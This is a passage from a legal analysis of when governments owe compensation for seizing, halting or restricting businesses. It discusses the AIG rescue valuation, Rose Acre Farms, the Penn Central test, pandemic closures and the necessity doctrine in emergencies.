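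AIG's case differs in the government's favour, though, because its shares owed much of their value to the loan, while the shipping company's $20,000 was worth the same with or without the agency's permission. Paying the shareholders the full value of their shares after the rescue would mean paying them for a benefit that the public had supplied.

A week after Wheeler ruled, the Supreme Court decided *Horne v. Department of Agriculture*, which weakened this argument. A federal programme required raisin handlers to set aside part of their crop for the government. The government argued that the programme raised raisin prices and that this benefit should be deducted from the compensation. The Court refused to consider what prices would have been without the programme and used the market value at the time of the taking. The *Harvard Law Review* comment argues that Starr could likewise claim the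 market value of AIG's stock and would not have to show what the stock would have been worth without the loan.

That would make the date of valuation crucial. Wheeler had found that the government had no binding right to the equity until September 22. By then the New York Fed had already lent AIG $37 billion, so the market was valuing a company that had been rescued, at least for the moment. But the comment also acknowledges an exception to *Horne*'s rule that lets courts count some benefits of a government action as well as its costs. A loan that saved one company is a more specific benefit than a steadier raisin market, so *Horne* does not settle whether courts can count it.

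When officials attach a demand to a loan that they had no power to make, it is better to measure the firm's loss by assuming that it would have received the loan without the demand. Assuming that it would have received no loan lets the government defend an unlawful price by saying that it could have withheld its help. But the better baseline doesn't justify Kothari's $35.4 billion, which assumed that AIG would have received the same loan at no extra cost. A court should ask what lawful loan the Federal Reserve would probably have made, and neither side's damages expert gave Wheeler a figure based on such a loan.

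If the demand was lawful, as Judge Wallach thought, the government has a much stronger case for comparing the shareholders' outcome with what would have happened without a rescue. Their only complaint would then be that the public should bear the cost of a lawful act, and the public had already given them more than it took.

### Did the government keep a profit from an unlawful demand?

Wheeler thought common sense favoured returning the money the government had made. Under his decision, a government that rescues a company from bankruptcy could impose almost any terms and never pay damages, which he called "a troubling feature". He followed the precedents on loss "with some reluctance".

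He put the government's gain at $22.7 billion, while Prost referred to a gain of at least $17.6 billion on the shares and about $6.7 billion in interest and fees. These figures are compatible, because they measure different things:

| Sum | What it measures |
|---|---|
| At least $17.6 billion | Gain from selling the stock that the government obtained through the disputed equity term |
| About $6.7 billion | Interest and fees on the original credit line |
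| $22.7 billion | Net return on all federal aid to AIG, which eventually reached about $182.3 billion |

The government sold 1.66 billion common shares in 2011 and 2012 for $51.6 billion. Only about 563 million of them, or 34 percent, came from the disputed preferred stock. Their proportional share of the proceeds was $17.6 billion. Nearly all of that was gain, because the government had paid for the stock only by forgiving $500,000 in loans.

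The other shares came from preferred stock that the Treasury had acquired in later rounds of aid. The Treasury paid $40 billion for some of this stock and received more for providing a $30 billion credit facility. It exchanged the preferred stock for common shares, which sold for about $34 billion, at least $6 billion less than it had paid. This loss helps explain why the net return on all the aid is lower than the $24.3 billion combined return from the original loan and the shares from the equity term.

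Wheeler was therefore mistaken when he described the $22.7 billion as revenue from the stock that the government had illegally taken. If the government had to give up its gain from the equity term, the right starting point would be about $17.6 billion, because the interest and fees were the price of borrowing and Wheeler did not hold them unlawful.

At trial, Starr asked for the stake's value in September 2008, and Wheeler did not treat the case as a claim for the government's profits. On appeal, according to the law firm Mintz (2017), Starr sought a market value of $24.5 billion to $35.4 billion, or at least the $18.3 billion it said the government had made from selling the stake.

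Private law offers some support for a claim to the government's profit. A trustee who profits by breaching her duty may have to give up the profit even if the beneficiary lost nothing, since otherwise she would gain from the breach. The same reasoning could apply to officials who exceed their powers. But the government earned its profit by taking a large risk with public money, and giving that profit to the shareholders would have rewarded them for a risk that taxpayers bore. The Department of Justice noted that losses on the loan would have reduced what the New York Fed pays to the Treasury, and calculated the return on all the aid at 5.7 percent a year.

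This is a good reason not to give the shareholders the whole profit, but it does not solve Wheeler's problem. If compensation depends only on the owner's loss, measured against what the owner would have had in bankruptcy, the government owes little for breaking the legal limits on emergency lending when the borrower is about to fail.

### The car dealers

Wheeler took his test for economic loss from a Federal Circuit decision about the rescue of General Motors and Chrysler. The government allegedly required the two car makers to close dealerships as a condition of receiving public money during the same financial crisis. Former dealers sued for the loss of their franchises and businesses. In 2012 the Court of Federal Claims let *Colonial Chevrolet v. United States* and a companion case continue, and the government appealed.

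The Federal Circuit ruled in *A&D Auto Sales v. United States* (2014) that the dealers had to allege that their franchises would have had some value without the government's intervention, and that they had not done so. They could allege either that the car makers would have avoided bankruptcy on their own or that the franchises would have kept some value in a bankruptcy. If the dealers would have lost everything anyway, the closures had caused them no financial loss. The court let them amend their complaints.

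The result is harsher for the dealers than for AIG's shareholders. On the scale of the invented example, a dealer's franchise was worth 0 with no rescue, perhaps 100 with a rescue that spared it, and 0 with the rescue that took place. The shareholders kept 20. The government argued that the benefit of the rescue cancelled out the loss, but a closed dealer got no share of that benefit, while other dealers went on selling cars for the rescued companies.

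Wheeler called *A&D Auto Sales* "closely analogous" to AIG's case, but the dealers were claiming a taking, not an illegal exaction. The Federal Circuit therefore did not have to decide how to measure the loss when officials demand something they have no right to. Unlike Wheeler's ruling, which was vacated, *A&D Auto Sales* still binds the Court of Federal Claims in takings cases.

### Northern Rock and the European rule

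Legislators can avoid some of this uncertainty by choosing the baseline themselves. Britain did so with Northern Rock, a mortgage bank that could not raise enough money in the markets in 2007. The Bank of England lent to it, and the Treasury guaranteed its deposits. In February 2008 Parliament passed the Banking (Special Provisions) Act, and the government took over all the shares.

The Act required an independent valuer to assume that the state had withdrawn its financial support and would provide no more. A compensation order then added the assumptions that the bank could not continue as a going concern and was in administration, a British insolvency procedure. On those assumptions, the valuer found that the shares were worth nothing.

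The shareholders objected that the bank had been solvent, with more assets than debts, and that the assumptions gave the government a windfall. A central bank is supposed to lend to solvent banks in a panic, so the shareholders argued that an insolvency without such help was an artificial comparison. The English courts rejected the challenge in 2009.

The European Court of Human Rights declared the shareholders' complaint inadmissible in *Grainger and Others v. United Kingdom* (2012). It gave the British authorities wide latitude in a financial crisis. In its view, Parliament could decide that shareholders should not benefit from value that only public support had created, since letting them benefit would encourage other banks to rely on the same help.

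Wheeler used much the same reasoning about AIG. However, Parliament had authorised the takeover of Northern Rock and had set out the central assumption for valuing it in the same Act. In AIG's case, Wheeler himself chose the baseline almost seven years after the rescue, having just found that Congress had not authorised the equity demand.

The European Union adopted a general version of this baseline in its 2014 directive on failing banks. Authorities may cancel a failing bank's shares or reduce its debts without waiting for ordinary insolvency proceedings. Under the "no creditor worse off" principle, shareholders and creditors are guaranteed not to lose more than they would have in those proceedings. After the authorities act, an independent valuer estimates what each group would have received if the bank had entered insolvency at the time of the decision, ignoring any extraordinary public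 support. Anyone who did worse is entitled to the difference, normally paid from a fund that banks contribute to.

Under this rule, shareholders who would have received 0 in insolvency and were left with 20 are owed nothing. If they would have received 30, they are owed 10. The rule sets a minimum based on what the bank was worth without help, so shareholders have no claim to the extra value that a rescue creates. It suits lawful interventions in failing banks, where insolvency is the realistic alternative. It does not settle what the government should pay when it rescues a firm on unlawful terms.

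## When does stopping a business count as taking its property?

A government order that stops a business usually does not count as taking its property, even if the owner loses a lot of money. Courts seldom find a taking unless officials have seized or occupied something. The valuation arguments that decided the AIG trial matter only if the owner first shows that a taking occurred.

American courts analyze these claims in a fairly settled sequence. They identify the property that the order affected, then ask whether the government seized or occupied it, and then whether the order destroyed all of its economic value. If the answer to either question is yes, the act is usually a per se taking, which counts as a taking whatever its public purpose. Otherwise, courts apply the Penn Central test, which weighs the economic impact on the owner, the owner's reasonable investment-backed expectations,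 and the character of the government's action. Lawyers call a restriction that goes too far under this test a regulatory taking.

### Is there any property to take?

In *College Savings Bank v. Florida Prepaid* (1999), the Supreme Court treated a company's assets and goodwill as property, but not the activity of doing business and making a profit. A firm ordered to stop work therefore needs to identify something it owned, such as buildings, machines, stock or trade secrets, and explain what the order did to it.

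American Pelagic Fishing had refitted a freezer trawler to catch mackerel and herring off the Atlantic coast, and it held federal permits to do so. Congress then cancelled the permits and barred ships of that size from the fishery. The trial court awarded the company about $37 million, but the Federal Circuit reversed the award in 2004 because owning a ship does not include a right to fish in waters that the federal government controls. The company still had its trawler and could use it elsewhere. A business that depends on a revocable permit has a weak claim when the government revokes it, even if the business bought expensive equipment in reliance on the permit.

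### Seizure and occupation

*Loretto v. Teleprompter*, a 1982 cable television case, established that a permanent physical occupation of property is always a taking, however small. In 2015, *Horne* applied the same strictness to goods. The raisin programme in that case had required growers to give up 47 percent of their crop in one season and 30 percent in the next. Chief Justice John Roberts acknowledged that a limit on raisin production might cost growers just as much without being a taking. The legal result can therefore depend on whether the government takes goods or restricts what the owner may do with them, even when the economic effect is the same.

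An occupation can be a taking even if it is temporary or intermittent. California let union organisers enter farms for up to three hours a day on 120 days a year. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that this was a per se taking of the growers' right to keep people out. It made an exception for health and safety inspections that an owner must accept as a condition of a permit, so a regulator can usually send inspectors into a licensed plant without compensating the owner.

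### A coal mine and a gold mine

Two decisions about mines in the Second World War show how much depends on possession.

On May 1, 1943, the Interior Secretary took possession of most of the country's coal mines to avert a national strike. The government made mine officials run the mines as its agents, fly the American flag and put up placards reading "United States Property". One of the owners, Pewee Coal, got its mine back on October 12 and sued for its operating losses. In 1951, all nine justices agreed that the government had taken the mine. Justice Hugo Black, writing for four of them, reasoned that the government had gone into the mining business and must bear the losses like any other owner.

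Pewee had lost $36,128.96 over those months but received only $2,241.26. The trial court had found that government operation caused just that part of the loss, mainly through higher payments to the miners that the government had agreed to, and Pewee did not appeal. Four dissenting justices would have awarded nothing, because the company had not shown that the seizure left it worse off than the strike would have.

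This was an earlier version of the baseline problem in AIG. Black thought it irrelevant that Pewee might have lost more without the seizure, since the government had chosen to step in. But he wrote for only four justices, and Justice Stanley Reed, who supplied the fifth vote, would generally have held the government liable only for the additional losses it caused. A shareholder in AIG's position could therefore cite Black's opinion but could not present it as the Court's settled view.

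The gold mines fared worse. In 1942 the War Production Board was short of copper, mining machinery and, above all, skilled miners. On October 8 it ordered nonessential gold mines to close, hoping that their miners would move to copper mines, but few did. Operators had to stop breaking new ore within seven days and stop everything except maintenance within sixty. The Board exempted small mines, let others apply for exceptions, and kept the order in force until June 30, 1945.

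The Court of Claims held that six companies deserved compensation, and the government estimated its potential liability at $30 million to $60 million. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958). Justice Harold Burton stressed that the government had not occupied or used the mines and "had no need for the gold or the gold mines". He saw no legal difference between ordering the mines to shut and forbidding the use of scarce equipment, which would also have shut them. He added that temporary economic restrictions were insignificant beside the loss of life and freedom that war demands without compensation.

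Justice John Marshall Harlan dissented because the order had the same practical consequences for the owners as a temporary seizure. If anything, the consequences were worse, because the gold mines stood idle for more than two and a half years, while Pewee's mine kept producing coal throughout five months of government control. A rule based on the owner's loss would have favoured the gold companies.

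The rule makes more sense as a restraint on what the government may acquire for itself. Officials who run a mine get its coal, and the public should pay for what it uses, but officials who close a mine acquire nothing. In 1942, however, the Board closed the gold mines because it wanted to free their workers and equipment for other work. Burton answered that the order had not drafted any miner or forced any owner to sell machinery. He thus distinguished a loss that frees resources for the public from a transfer to the public, and later courts have mostly kept to that distinction. His reliance on the war is more open to dispute, since a firm closed in peacetime can argue that the comparison with soldiers' lives does not apply.

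### Losing all the value

An order that leaves the owner in possession can still be a per se taking if it removes all economically beneficial use of the property. The Supreme Court adopted this rule in *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992). David Lucas had paid $975,000 for two beachfront lots, and two years later the state passed a law that barred him from building houses on them. The trial court found that the lots had become worthless. The Court held that the state must pay unless its existing law of property or nuisance had already forbidden the houses.

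Under the rule, an owner who loses all of the property's value can recover in full, while an owner who loses 95 percent must go through the Penn Central test and may recover nothing. Few closed businesses lose everything, because they can usually sell their equipment, put the building to another use or reopen later.

There is also serious doubt whether the rule covers anything except land. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote in *Lucas* that owners of personal property (property other than land and buildings) should expect that new regulation might make it worthless, at least when its only economic use is sale or manufacture for sale. He cited a 1979 decision that let the government ban the sale of eagle feathers, including feathers that traders had acquired before the ban. The traders could still keep or exhibit their stock.

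Lower courts have not agreed on how far the wipeout rule reaches. When the First Circuit struck down the Massachusetts tobacco-formula law, the two judges in the majority gave different reasons, as Musser recounts. One thought that public disclosure wipes out a trade secret and is therefore a per se taking. The other would have limited the wipeout rule to land, but thought that the law failed the *Penn Central* test anyway. The second judge's reading of *Lucas* is better, given Scalia's words about goods for sale. *Horne* does not change this, because it concerned goods that the government took for itself.

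### The Penn Central test

Courts judge most claims over a halted business under the test from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978). The railway company that owned Grand Central Terminal wanted to build an office tower of more than fifty storeys on top of it, but New York's landmarks commission refused permission. The Supreme Court ruled that the refusal was not a taking.

On economic impact, the Court noted that the terminal could still earn a reasonable return and that the city let the company transfer some of its unused building rights to nearby sites. On expectations, the company could keep using the building as it had for 65 years. On the character of the action, the city had restricted the property under a general programme for preserving landmarks, without invading it.

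The Court assigned no weights to the factors, and Musser describes the meaning of "character" as often mysterious. Since *Lingle v. Chevron* (2005), judges in a takings case may no longer ask whether a regulation is an effective way to achieve its purpose. They should look at how heavy the burden on the owner is and how the regulation distributes it among owners. A firm therefore gains little in a takings case by proving that an order was foolish.

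The terminal's owner also argued that the city had taken all of one distinct asset, the space above the building, but the Court measured the loss against the whole site. Economic impact is the owner's loss divided by the value of the affected property, which lawyers call the denominator. An owner wants a small denominator, because it makes the loss proportionally larger, and the government wants a large one. If a company loses one of ten equally valuable product lines, the loss is 100 percent when the denominator is that line and 10 percent when it is the whole company.

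### Restrictions that end

A similar choice arises about how to treat time. In 1987 the Supreme Court held in *First English Evangelical Lutheran Church v. Los Angeles County* that when a regulation amounts to a taking, the government must pay for the period in which it applied, even if the regulation is later repealed. Owners hoped this meant that any total ban, however short, would count as a total loss for its duration.

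In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a temporary ban on using land is not automatically a taking. A planning agency had frozen development around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it prepared a plan to protect the water. Landowners argued that they had lost all use of their land during the freeze. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that a temporary ban cannot make land worthless, because its value recovers when the ban ends. Courts must therefore consider the years after the ban as well, and apply the Penn Central test. The landowners had not argued their case under that test, so they received nothing. Stevens added that a freeze of more than a year deserves special scepticism.

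A hypothetical piece of land yields the same income every year indefinitely and is valued at a discount rate of 8 percent. If the owner gets no income for the first 32 months, the land loses about 19 percent of its value. The same halt would take 32 of the 36 months of income, or 89 percent, from a product that would earn steadily for three years and then become obsolete. Stevens's argument that value comes back is sound for land but much weaker for things that quickly become obsolete.

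*Federal Circuit's Economic Failings Undo the Penn Central Test*, which criticizes three of that court's decisions, argues that the judges wrongly applied *Tahoe-Sierra*'s idea of property as a whole over time to *Penn Central* cases, since *Tahoe-Sierra* concerned the *Lucas* rule. This objection is only partly convincing. Stevens took the idea of the whole from *Penn Central* itself, so it is natural to apply it there. But he used it to show that the land had not lost all its value, which does not imply that any loss shorter than the property's life is too small to matter.

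A seizure can be a taking even if it is temporary. The government held Pewee's mine for less than six months, and no justice suggested that returning it prevented a taking. The return affected only the amount of compensation.

### How much did Rose Acre lose?

The dispute between the Department of Agriculture and Rose Acre Farms, an egg producer in Indiana, is the clearest example of how the choice of measure decides a case. Illness from one type of salmonella was rising, so in 1990 the department issued emergency rules that took effect on publication. If officials traced an outbreak to a flock and found the bacteria in manure or on egg-handling machinery, the farm could ship that flock's eggs to other states only for pasteurisation. Indiana imposed a similar limit on sales within the state.

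Officials traced outbreaks to three of Rose Acre's nine farms. For 25 months, until October 1992, the company had to sell eggs from one or more of them to "breaker" plants, which pasteurise eggs for products such as cake mix. *Uneasy over eggs*, an article on the litigation, summarises a brief in which the company's lawyer wrote that it diverted almost 700 million eggs this way. The trial court twice ruled that the restriction was a taking, and the second time it awarded about $5.4 million before interest and fees. The Federal Circuit reversed that ruling in *Rose Acre Farms, Inc. v. United States* (2009), in an opinion by Chief Judge Paul Michel.

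The two sides barely disagreed about prices and quantities. The three farms produced 135 million dozen eggs during the restrictions. They sold 57.4 percent as ordinary table eggs and diverted the other 42.6 percent. A diverted dozen sold for 6.10 cents less on average, about a tenth of its value.

The court's 2004 ruling in the same case had put the loss of value at 10.6 percent and the effect on profitability at no worse than a change from a 4.8 percent profit to a 6.3 percent loss. Both figures can describe the same sale. Suppose a batch of eggs costs $100 to produce and normally sells for $104.80. Cutting the price by 10.6 percent brings it to about $93.70, which turns a profit of $4.80 into a loss of $6.30. The eggs have lost about a tenth of their value, but the producer's profit has fallen by $11.10, more than twice its usual amount. On the evidence at the second trial, the judge put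 the fall in profit at 219 percent and called the impact severe.

This calculation applies only to the diverted eggs. Cutting the price of 42.6 percent of the three farms' eggs by 10.6 percent lowers the total value of their eggs by about 4.5 percent. The batch would then have sold for about $100, so on these figures the farms would have roughly broken even on their eggs.

Michel objected to relying on profit because the percentage depends so heavily on how profitable the business was to begin with. If *P* is the price, *C* the cost and *D* the price cut, the loss of value is *D*/*P* and the loss of profit is *D*/(*P* − *C*). As the profit margin shrinks, the second fraction grows without limit. If the business was only breaking even, it has no meaning, because it requires dividing by zero. He illustrated the problem with a product that costs $3 to make:

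| Price before the rule | Price after the rule | Loss of profit | Loss of value |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $5.00 | $1.00 | 200% | 80% |
| $3.20 | $2.80 | 200% | 12.5% |
| $3.02 | $2.98 | 200% | 1.3% |

Few people would call the third product's four-cent loss a taking, even though it lost the same percentage of its profit as the first product. Michel also pointed out that nearly all earlier cases had measured lost value, so the trial judge had nothing to compare the 219 percent loss of profit with.

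The value measure has the opposite weakness, because it can make a fatal loss look modest. A company with a 5 percent margin cannot survive a permanent 10 percent cut in its prices. Rose Acre survived because profits from its six unaffected farms covered the losses, which helped the government's case. A smaller company with only the three restricted farms might have closed after losing the same share of its eggs' value.

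### Which whole?

The parties could have measured the loss against several things, and each gave a different impression:

| Measured against | Loss |
|---|---|
| Value of the diverted eggs | About 10% |
| Value of all eggs from the three farms | About 4.5%, on the figures above |
| Profit on the eggs, as the trial court calculated it | 219% |
| Profit of the three farms, including other business losses | 699% over 19 months, according to Rose Acre's expert |
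| Profit of all nine farms | The trial court made no such comparison |

In its first ruling, the trial court considered only the restricted henhouses. According to a later Department of Justice petition, the Federal Circuit rejected that approach in 2004. Rose Acre's expert, Richard Just, then treated the business as the affected asset. He counted the cost of disinfecting henhouses and the eggs that ageing flocks failed to produce while the company waited for official decisions. Michel excluded most of these items as consequential damages, which are indirect losses that takings law generally does not compensate. Such losses may be the largest part of the harm to a business that has to stop.

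Neither the parties nor Michel defined the relevant property consistently. By the second appeal, Rose Acre's lawyer was arguing that it was the eggs, contradicting his own expert, and the government's lawyer was arguing that it was the egg-producing operation, contradicting the government's expert. Michel used all 135 million dozen eggs in one passage and only the diverted eggs in another. His 10 percent figure fits only the diverted eggs, but using all the eggs would have helped the government even more.

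The economist William Wade, in *Of shoes and ships, eggs and farms*, complained that neither the judges nor the parties had worked out whether the case was about eggs or farms, or about lost income or lost value. Rose Acre's lawyers raised the same problem in their *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Nalbandian, Clark and colleagues, 2009), which asked the Supreme Court to resolve the confusion over the denominator. The Court declined to hear the case in 2010. In 2017, in *Murr v. Wisconsin*, it gave some guidance for land, but this helps little with a company's products. It told judges to consider how state law divides a property, its physical characteristics and how the restriction affects the value of the owner's other holdings.

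With a loss of about 10 percent, Rose Acre could not win on the other factors. Its expectations counted in its favour, even in a heavily regulated industry, because the new rules rested on the discovery that a hen could pass salmonella directly into an egg. Scientists had previously thought it entered only through a cracked shell. But the character of the action counted strongly for the government. The rules covered almost every egg producer in the country, restricted only farms that tested positive, and protected people from a potentially fatal illness.

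### Why the turkey farmers won

The Federal Circuit had been more generous to Andrew and Elizabeth Yancey, who kept a flock of breeder turkeys. In 1983 and 1984, the Department of Agriculture imposed a quarantine against avian influenza that barred the interstate sale of their stock, so they sold the birds for slaughter, according to Judge Philip Miller's *Opinion on Defendant’s Motion for Partial Summary Judgment*. The Claims Court, which then heard such cases, found a taking. The government appealed, and the Yanceys asked for more money. In the 1990 appeal decision, Judge Carl Muecke upheld the finding of a taking.

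The Yanceys' birds were healthy, and the quarantine cost the couple 77 percent of the flock's value. Michel distinguished their case from Rose Acre's mainly because that strain of influenza posed little risk to people. The department imposed the quarantine to protect other farmers' birds, but it restricted Rose Acre's eggs to protect the people who ate them.

The size of the loss alone cannot explain the outcomes. In 1915 the Supreme Court refused compensation to a Los Angeles brickyard owner whose business the city had banned from a residential area, although by Michel's figures his land had lost 87.5 percent of its value. In 2003 the Federal Circuit also denied payment to a shipping company whose single-hulled tank barges had lost 13.1 percent of their value after Congress required double hulls. Michel treated that case as the closest match to Rose Acre's. *Yancey* shows that the government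 can have to pay when a prohibition ruins harmless property for the benefit of other people's businesses. But that case is an exception, and the government can usually describe an emergency order as protection for the public.

### The plant at Barnwell

The federal government encouraged private companies to reprocess spent nuclear reactor fuel, then changed its mind about the technology. Reprocessing separates out plutonium, which reactors can reuse but which can also go into weapons. In the early 1970s, Allied-General Nuclear Services began building a reprocessing plant at Barnwell, South Carolina, under a construction permit from regulators.

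On April 7, 1977, President Jimmy Carter announced that the United States would indefinitely defer commercial reprocessing, hoping to discourage other countries from producing plutonium. He said the Barnwell plant in particular would get no federal encouragement or money. Regulators then ended the licensing proceedings, and the plant never received an operating licence. President Ronald Reagan lifted the ban in 1981, but by then the company saw no commercial future for it.

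The owners sued, claiming a taking, and lost in the Federal Circuit in *Allied-General Nuclear Services v. United States* (1988). The court held that owners have no right to use property in a way that endangers the public when reasonable regulation forbids it, and it accepted that the spread of weapons material was such a danger. The government had not seized the plant. The company had only hoped for an operating licence, and official encouragement did not amount to a promise that the policy would last.

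This goes further than *Rose Acre*, where officials had found bacteria on the farms and the company could still sell its eggs at a discount. Barnwell had harmed nobody, and its owners could not use it for the one purpose they had built it to serve. Carter was partly concerned about the example that American reprocessing would set abroad. If a danger that remote is enough to defeat a claim, a company will find it hard to win compensation for a halt by arguing that its own facility was safe. Its claim would be stronger if it already had a licence to operate.

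### Closures during the pandemic

In 2020, governors and mayors closed more businesses at once than any American authority had before. Many owners sued for compensation, and those with restaurants, gyms and shops almost always lost. The New Mexico Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that the state's public health orders could not support a claim for a regulatory taking. In 2022 the Fifth Circuit rejected a claim by a tanning salon in Columbus, Mississippi, which the city had closed for about seven weeks. In 2023 the Fourth Circuit rejected a similar claim against a North Carolina county that had kept non-resident owners away from their beach houses for 45 days.

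Judges reasoned much as they had in the older cases. The authorities had not occupied anyone's premises. The closures were too short to wipe out the value of any property, and they applied to whole categories of business. Judges also gave officials considerable latitude in dealing with a contagious disease, though how far an emergency by itself cancels the duty to pay is a harder question. Closed firms did receive a great deal of public money, but it came through programmes that Congress created, such as the forgivable loans of the Paycheck Protection Program, rather than as compensation under the Takings Clause.

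Landlords have had more success. A federal order in September 2020 barred them from evicting many tenants who had stopped paying rent. In 2024, the Federal Circuit ruled in *Darby Development Co. v. United States* that landlords could pursue a claim for a physical taking. It relied on *Cedar Point*, because the order forced owners to let other people stay on their property. The ruling only allowed the claim to go forward, but landlords still had a better legal argument than restaurant owners, even when the landlords had lost a smaller share of their income.

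### Offshore wind farms

When the Interior Department halted offshore wind farms in 2025, the developers negotiated or went to court to resume work. In April the department stopped construction of Empire Wind, off New York, and it lifted the order a month later after negotiations. On August 22 it stopped Revolution Wind, off Rhode Island, which was about 80 percent complete. Its developers sued in federal district court in Washington, and on September 22 Judge Royce Lamberth let work resume. On December 22 the department suspended five projects, including these two, on national security grounds. By early February 2026, judges had allowed work on all five to restart.

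No one appears to have been awarded compensation for the stoppages. Claimants have six years to sue in the Court of Federal Claims, so a claim could still come, but a takings claim would face every difficulty described above. The government did not occupy the sites, and the interruptions lasted only weeks. Each project will probably earn income for decades once it is running, so the loss would be a small fraction of the project's total value.

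The developers may have a better argument under their leases, because a federal offshore lease is a contract as well as property. In 2000 the Supreme Court ordered the government to return $156 million to two oil companies because it had breached their leases by applying a new law that delayed approval of their exploration plans off North Carolina. The statute governing offshore leases also requires the government to pay just compensation when the Interior Secretary suspends operations on the Defense Secretary's recommendation during a war or declared national emergency. A suspension under the department's ordinary regulations would not automatically qualify, even if officials gave national security as the reason.

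## Does an emergency cancel the duty to pay?

An emergency can cancel the duty to pay, but American courts disagree about when. Governments rely on two arguments. One is that the owner never had a right to use the property in a dangerous way, so a ban takes nothing from her. The other, known as the necessity doctrine, is that the danger was so immediate that officials could destroy even harmless property to stop it.

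The argument that an emergency cancels the duty to pay depends on different facts from the argument that the property is itself dangerous, though lawyers often merge the two. Saxer's *Necessity Exceptions to Takings* identifies four kinds of exception called necessity, covering destruction, public health, nuisance and the police power (the government's power to restrict conduct and property to protect public health and safety). A polluting factory can be a danger for decades without any emergency, while a sound house in the path of a fire threatens nobody by itself.

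### Did the owner have a right to the dangerous use?

Peter Mugler built a brewery in Kansas in 1877, when brewing was legal. Kansas then banned alcohol, which cut the brewery's value from about $10,000 to at most $2,500. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the Supreme Court held that the ban was not a taking of his property.

The Court reasoned that everyone holds property on the condition that they don't use it to injure the public, and that the legislature decides which uses are injurious. On this view, an owner who loses an injurious use has lost nothing that belonged to him. The argument's weak point is that lawmakers could cancel a property right just by calling its use harmful, which would leave owners with very little constitutional protection. Mugler's beer was no more harmful after the ban than before it. *Lucas*, the 1992 beachfront case, limited the argument for land that a law makes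 worthless. The state must compensate the owner unless it shows that its existing law already prohibited the use.

*Miller v. Schoene* (1928) is a harder test. Red cedars carry a fungus that does them little harm but ruins apple trees nearby. Virginia made owners cut down infected cedars near orchards. Owners could keep the timber, and those who sued got $100 towards the cost of felling, but they got nothing for the value of the standing trees. The Supreme Court upheld the law.

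The cedar owners had done nothing except own trees. The disease needed both species, so a state that preferred cedars could have cut down the orchards instead. The Court held that a state forced to choose between two kinds of property may save the one it considers more valuable. It did not decide whether the cedars were a nuisance under the older common law. The holding gives a good reason to let Virginia cut down the cedars, but it doesn't explain why their owners should bear the cost of protecting someone else's apples. The Federal Circuit required payment for a similar sacrifice in *Yancey*, the turkey quarantine case.

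Some courts have gone further and held that the Takings Clause does not apply at all when officials use the police power. In 2008 the Federal Circuit denied compensation on this ground to a drug wholesaler that nobody had accused of wrongdoing. Prosecutors had seized about $150,000 worth of its medicines as evidence against a pharmacy and kept them until they expired.

A rule that exempts every exercise of the police power from compensation is too broad. Nearly every regulation is an exercise of that power, so the rule would abolish regulatory takings claims, which the Federal Circuit itself continues to hear. Authority to act under the police power doesn't settle whether the government must pay compensation.

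### When can officials destroy harmless property?

The necessity doctrine began as a defence for individuals. At common law, anyone could pull down a house to stop a fire from spreading, and the owner could not sue. Courts then reasoned that the owner has no better claim when a public official destroys the house, so the government owes nothing either.

Showing that officials acted properly in an emergency doesn't show that the public owes no compensation. A neighbour who pulls down a house to save the town owes nothing because she did nothing wrong, but the Takings Clause covers lawful acts too.

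The leading case, *Bowditch v. Boston* (1879), is also narrower than it looks, because the Supreme Court was applying Massachusetts law. City fire officials had stopped a fire by demolishing a building that was not yet burning, and the Court denied the owner compensation. A Massachusetts statute did compensate owners when the fire officials jointly ordered a demolition, but Bowditch had failed to show that they had.

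The Supreme Court applied the same idea to the Fifth Amendment in *United States v. Caltex* (1952). According to Judge Benson's account in *TrinCo Investment Co. v. United States* (2013), the US Army requisitioned oil facilities in the Philippines on December 25, 1941, as Japanese forces advanced, and finished demolishing them on December 31, while Japanese troops were entering the area. The Army paid the oil companies for fuel and vehicles but not for the plants, and the Court held that it owed nothing for them.

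The companies were blameless, and their plants were dangerous only because an enemy was about to capture them. Justice William Douglas argued in dissent that the Army had destroyed the plants to help win the war, not because they were a nuisance, and should pay for them as it would pay for requisitioned food. The ruling against payment is easier to defend on the ground that the companies were about to lose the plants anyway.

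Lee (2015), in *Emergency Takings*, finds it puzzling that the government must pay for property it confiscates in an emergency but not for property it destroys. One justification Lee discusses is that the owner of a demolished house shares responsibility for the danger because the building could have fed the fire. This supplements the necessity argument with an idea from nuisance law. It is unconvincing because the neighbours whose houses survived usually had buildings that would burn just as well.

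### How immediate must the danger be?

In the summer of 2008, wildfires spread through the Shasta-Trinity National Forest in California. The Forest Service lit fires on and near land belonging to the timber company TrinCo and a family trust, to burn off vegetation before the wildfires reached it. The owners claimed that the wildfires would never have touched their land and that the government's fires had destroyed 1,782 acres of timber worth about $6.6 million.

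The trial court dismissed the case, accepting the government's argument that necessity covers anything done to fight a fire. The Federal Circuit reversed in 2013. Judge Benson wrote that the defence requires an actual emergency, an imminent danger and an actually necessary response. Only about 2 percent of the 2.1-million-acre forest was burning when the Forest Service burned the private timber. Benson thought it would be "a remarkable thing" if the government could take a citizen's property for free when it could just as easily have used its own.

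He drew the requirement of imminence from earlier Supreme Court cases. In an 1851 case, the Court upheld an award against an army officer who had forced a trader to take his goods on an expedition into Mexico. An officer may seize property in war only if the danger is immediate or the need is too urgent to allow delay. A danger that leaves officials weeks to deliberate, however serious, is hard to fit within this rule.

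The 2013 decision only let the claim proceed and did not define "actually necessary". Back in the trial court, the owners argued that the government must pay unless officials had only one feasible option. In *TrinCo Investment Company et al v. USA* (2017), Judge Bush rejected this argument and held that the officials' choice had to be reasonable given the information they had at the time, and that judges should not assess it with hindsight.

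She still refused to decide the case without a trial. California's governor and the president had both declared a state of emergency, but the experts disagreed about how fast the fires were spreading and whether they threatened anything when officials burned each piece of land. An official declaration therefore does not prove that the defence applies. *Of Fires and Floods* (Shapiro, 2026) reports that the trial never took place because TrinCo dropped its claim in 2019.

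The owners' rule would have made the defence almost useless, since officials nearly always have more than one option. But a reasonableness test is easier to meet than the word "necessary" suggests. Suppose firefighters could stop a fire by burning either public land or a private forest, and both choices are reasonable. Under Bush's test, they can burn the private forest without compensating the owner, which is close to the outcome Benson found remarkable.

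### Would the property have been lost anyway?

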